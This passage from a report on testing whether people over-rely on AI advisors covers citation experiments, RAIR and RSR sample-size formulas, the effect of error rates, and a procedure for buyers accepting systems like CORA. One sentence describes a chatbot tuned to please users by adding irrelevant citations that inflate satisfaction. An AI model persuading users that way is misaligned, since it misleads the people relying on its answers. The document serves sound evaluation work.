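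The citation experiment could likewise make 25% of the answers wrong for every type of citation. Each person would answer 32 questions and get wrong advice on eight of them, two for each type. The program would randomly choose which version of each question a person sees, so that the hard questions don't all end up with one type of citation. People would rate the passages only after giving their final answer. They would also answer a few extra questions twice without advice, so that the researchers can measure the effect of thinking again. Afterwards the researchers would tell them which advice was wrong.

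The main comparison is between wrong answers with an on-topic passage and wrong answers with no citation. If RSR is lower with the passage, the passage causes people to abandon right answers. If RSR is the same in both cases, the dermatology result probably has more to do with how physicians who were persuaded rate passages.

The number of usable cases for each type of citation depends on the difference the researchers want to detect:

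> Cases per type = 7.84 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] ÷ (*a* − *b*)²

Here *a* and *b* are the two RSR values, and 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If RSR is 65% without a citation and 50% with one, the formula gives 167 cases per type. The dermatology study had 48 cases in total.

The researchers also have to correct for repeated answers from the same person. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard correction, which multiplies the sample size by 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1). Here *m* is the number of cases per person and *ρ* is how similar one person's answers are to each other, usually between 0 and 0.2. If people start out right 70% of the time, each person supplies about 1.4 usable cases per type, so with *ρ* at 0.2 the correction is 1.08.

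| RSR without a citation | RSR with an on-topic passage | Cases needed per type | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 45% | 94 | About 72 |
| 65% | 50% | 167 | About 130 |
| 65% | 55% | 373 | About 290 |

About 130 people would be a sensible minimum, but the study would need more if some drop out or the researchers want to make several comparisons. Raees and Papangelis found that experiments had about 309 participants on average, but 20 of the 22 used lay people, who are much easier to recruit than physicians.

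The experiment also needs many questions. In Mishra and colleagues' data, accuracy varied a lot from car to car but hardly at all from person to person. With only a dozen questions, the result could depend on a few unusual ones, no matter how many people took part. It would be safer to give each person 32 questions drawn at random from a pool of about 100.

This design would show whether a citation causes harm, but not whether citations do more good than harm in practice. It removes the usual link between good citations and right answers, so people who sensibly rely on that link will do worse than they would with a real system.

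### Why easier measures don't work

Questionnaires, ratings and click counts are cheaper than a reliance test, and companies often have them already. But these measures can miss a change in reliance or falsely indicate one.

Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, while RSR barely changed (71.9% and 69.5%). Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it, so a trust questionnaire would not have shown the improvement. PaperTrail lowered trust but did not measurably change reliance. People's confidence in their own decisions is no better than trust at showing whether they rely on the right answers. In the 400-person test of three interventions described in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, some groups became more confident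 after relying on the AI badly.

A developer who tunes a chatbot to please its users could raise its satisfaction scores by adding irrelevant citations. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed which of two AI search answers people preferred, and found that preference was linked almost as strongly to irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.27) as to supporting ones (0.29).

A click shows that someone opened a source, but not that they understood it or made a better decision. In the dermatology study, physicians had to judge every citation before they could continue, but they still abandoned 15 of 23 right answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer.

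Counting how often people agree with the AI doesn't show whether they rely on the right answers either. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) considers an AI that is right two thirds of the time and people who follow it two thirds of the time. On yes-or-no questions, these people could be right every time if they follow only the right advice, or only a third of the time if they follow all the wrong advice and reject half of the right advice.

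These measures are still useful because click counts can show that nobody notices a link, and interviews can help explain why people ignored a warning. But the decision to release a system should depend on what people do when its answers are wrong.

### How the error rate changes the result

The same behaviour can look good or bad depending on how often the advice is wrong. In the dermatology study, physicians started out wrong in 27% of the cases where CORA was right, and started out right in 52% of the cases where it was wrong. Leaving aside cases where both were right or both were wrong:

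> Change in accuracy = share of right advice × 27% × RAIR − share of wrong advice × 52% × (1 − RSR)

The table applies this to the two patterns of behaviour in the study. "Easily persuaded" uses the rates for citations that seemed supportive, and "sceptical" uses the rates for those that didn't.

| Share of advice that is wrong | Easily persuaded (RAIR 76.9%, RSR 34.8%) | Sceptical (RAIR 34.0%, RSR 92.0%) |
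|---|---|---|
| 5% | +17.7 points | +8.4 points |
| 12.5% (as in the study) | +13.6 points | +7.4 points |
| 25% | +6.8 points | +5.7 points |
| 50% | −6.8 points | +2.4 points |

Easily persuaded users gain about twice as much from accurate advice as sceptical users do, but sceptical users do better when more than about 28% of the advice is wrong. A company that tests its chatbot on easy questions, which it mostly answers correctly, will therefore tend to favour the most persuasive design.

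Mishra and colleagues found the same thing. Adding both the separate verdicts and explanations raised the share of correct decisions from 61.8% to 66.9%. People followed right advice more often (77.4%, up from 67.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4%, down from 43.8%). If half the advice had been wrong instead of a quarter, the 5.1-point gain would have shrunk to 0.6 points.

These calculations assume that people behave the same way whatever the error rate, which is probably false. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people who label data miss a larger share of their targets when targets are rare. In one experiment, they missed more than half when only 10% of the items were targets. If chatbot users respond similarly, they will be more watchful in a test where half the answers are wrong than with a chatbot that is seldom wrong.

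A run of right answers may also make people less careful about checking later ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong rather than right, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones.

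Testers therefore have to compromise on the error rate. If only 2% of the answers are wrong, as with a good chatbot perhaps, a person who answers 32 questions will usually see one error or none. If testers make about a quarter of the answers wrong, they get enough errors to measure RSR, and can then recalculate the overall benefit for the real error rate. They should start the test with a run of right answers, and give a separate group far fewer errors to see whether its RSR is lower.

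### An acceptance procedure

A hospital that is buying a system like CORA, or a regulator reviewing one, could ask the developer for:

- the exact version it plans to release, including the model, the prompt, the documents and the screen
- the system's error rate on questions that the buyer chose and the developer hasn't seen
- the wrong answers it gave on those questions, with their citations
- a version of the test screen that can show chosen answers, including wrong ones

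The system's own mistakes make a better test than invented ones. CORA tended to fail on questions that physicians also found hard. The physicians' initial answers were right on 73% of the questions CORA got right but only 52% of those it got wrong. Errors planted in easy questions would be easier to catch, so the test would make people look better at catching the system's errors than they are.

Researchers already test doctors by planting errors in a model's advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, which contained serious deliberate errors in three of the cases. Physicians who also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning. That score combines cases with right and wrong advice,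 so a buyer would still need RAIR and RSR to know whether the warnings also made physicians less likely to follow good advice. Trained staff still need to be tested. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and those who got advice with planted errors still scored significantly lower than those who got error-free advice.

The buyer should recruit people who will use the system and set the limits before the test starts. The limits below are examples for a clinical system. The last one comes from *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which lists signs of excessive reliance.

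| What to measure | Stop the release if | Result in the dermatology study |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with and without the system, at its real error rate | There is no clear gain | 82.6% against 70.8%: pass |
| RSR | The low end of its 95% confidence interval is below 80% | 64.6%, with a low end of 51%: stop |
| RSR with citations and without them | Citations lower it by more than 10 points | Unknown, because everyone saw citations |
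| How often wrong advice overturns right answers, and how often right advice corrects wrong ones | Wrong advice succeeds more often | 35.4% against 64.3%: pass |

The last limit can catch severe failures but is too weak by itself. Even with citations that seemed supportive, right advice persuaded physicians more often than wrong advice did (76.9% against 65.2%), so the system would pass even though physicians abandoned most of their right answers when it contradicted them. The procedure therefore also needs a minimum RSR.

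A system with an RSR of 85% would need about 200 independent cases to pass that minimum. If each person sees eight wrong answers and starts out right on half of them, correcting for several answers from the same person raises this to 320 cases, or about 80 people. Comparing answers with and without citations takes a larger test, like the experiment above.

RAIR and RSR only suit people who can attempt the question themselves. Most grant applicants don't know the deadline before they ask, so there would be almost no cases for measuring RSR. The funding agency can skip asking applicants for their own answer first and show them right and wrong deadlines, with a link to the notice. It should stop the release if more applicants accept wrong dates than its limit allows, even if applicants accept nearly all the right ones.

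The buyer should repeat the test whenever the developer changes the model or the screen. A better model makes fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot, and people used to right answers may have stopped checking for mistakes.
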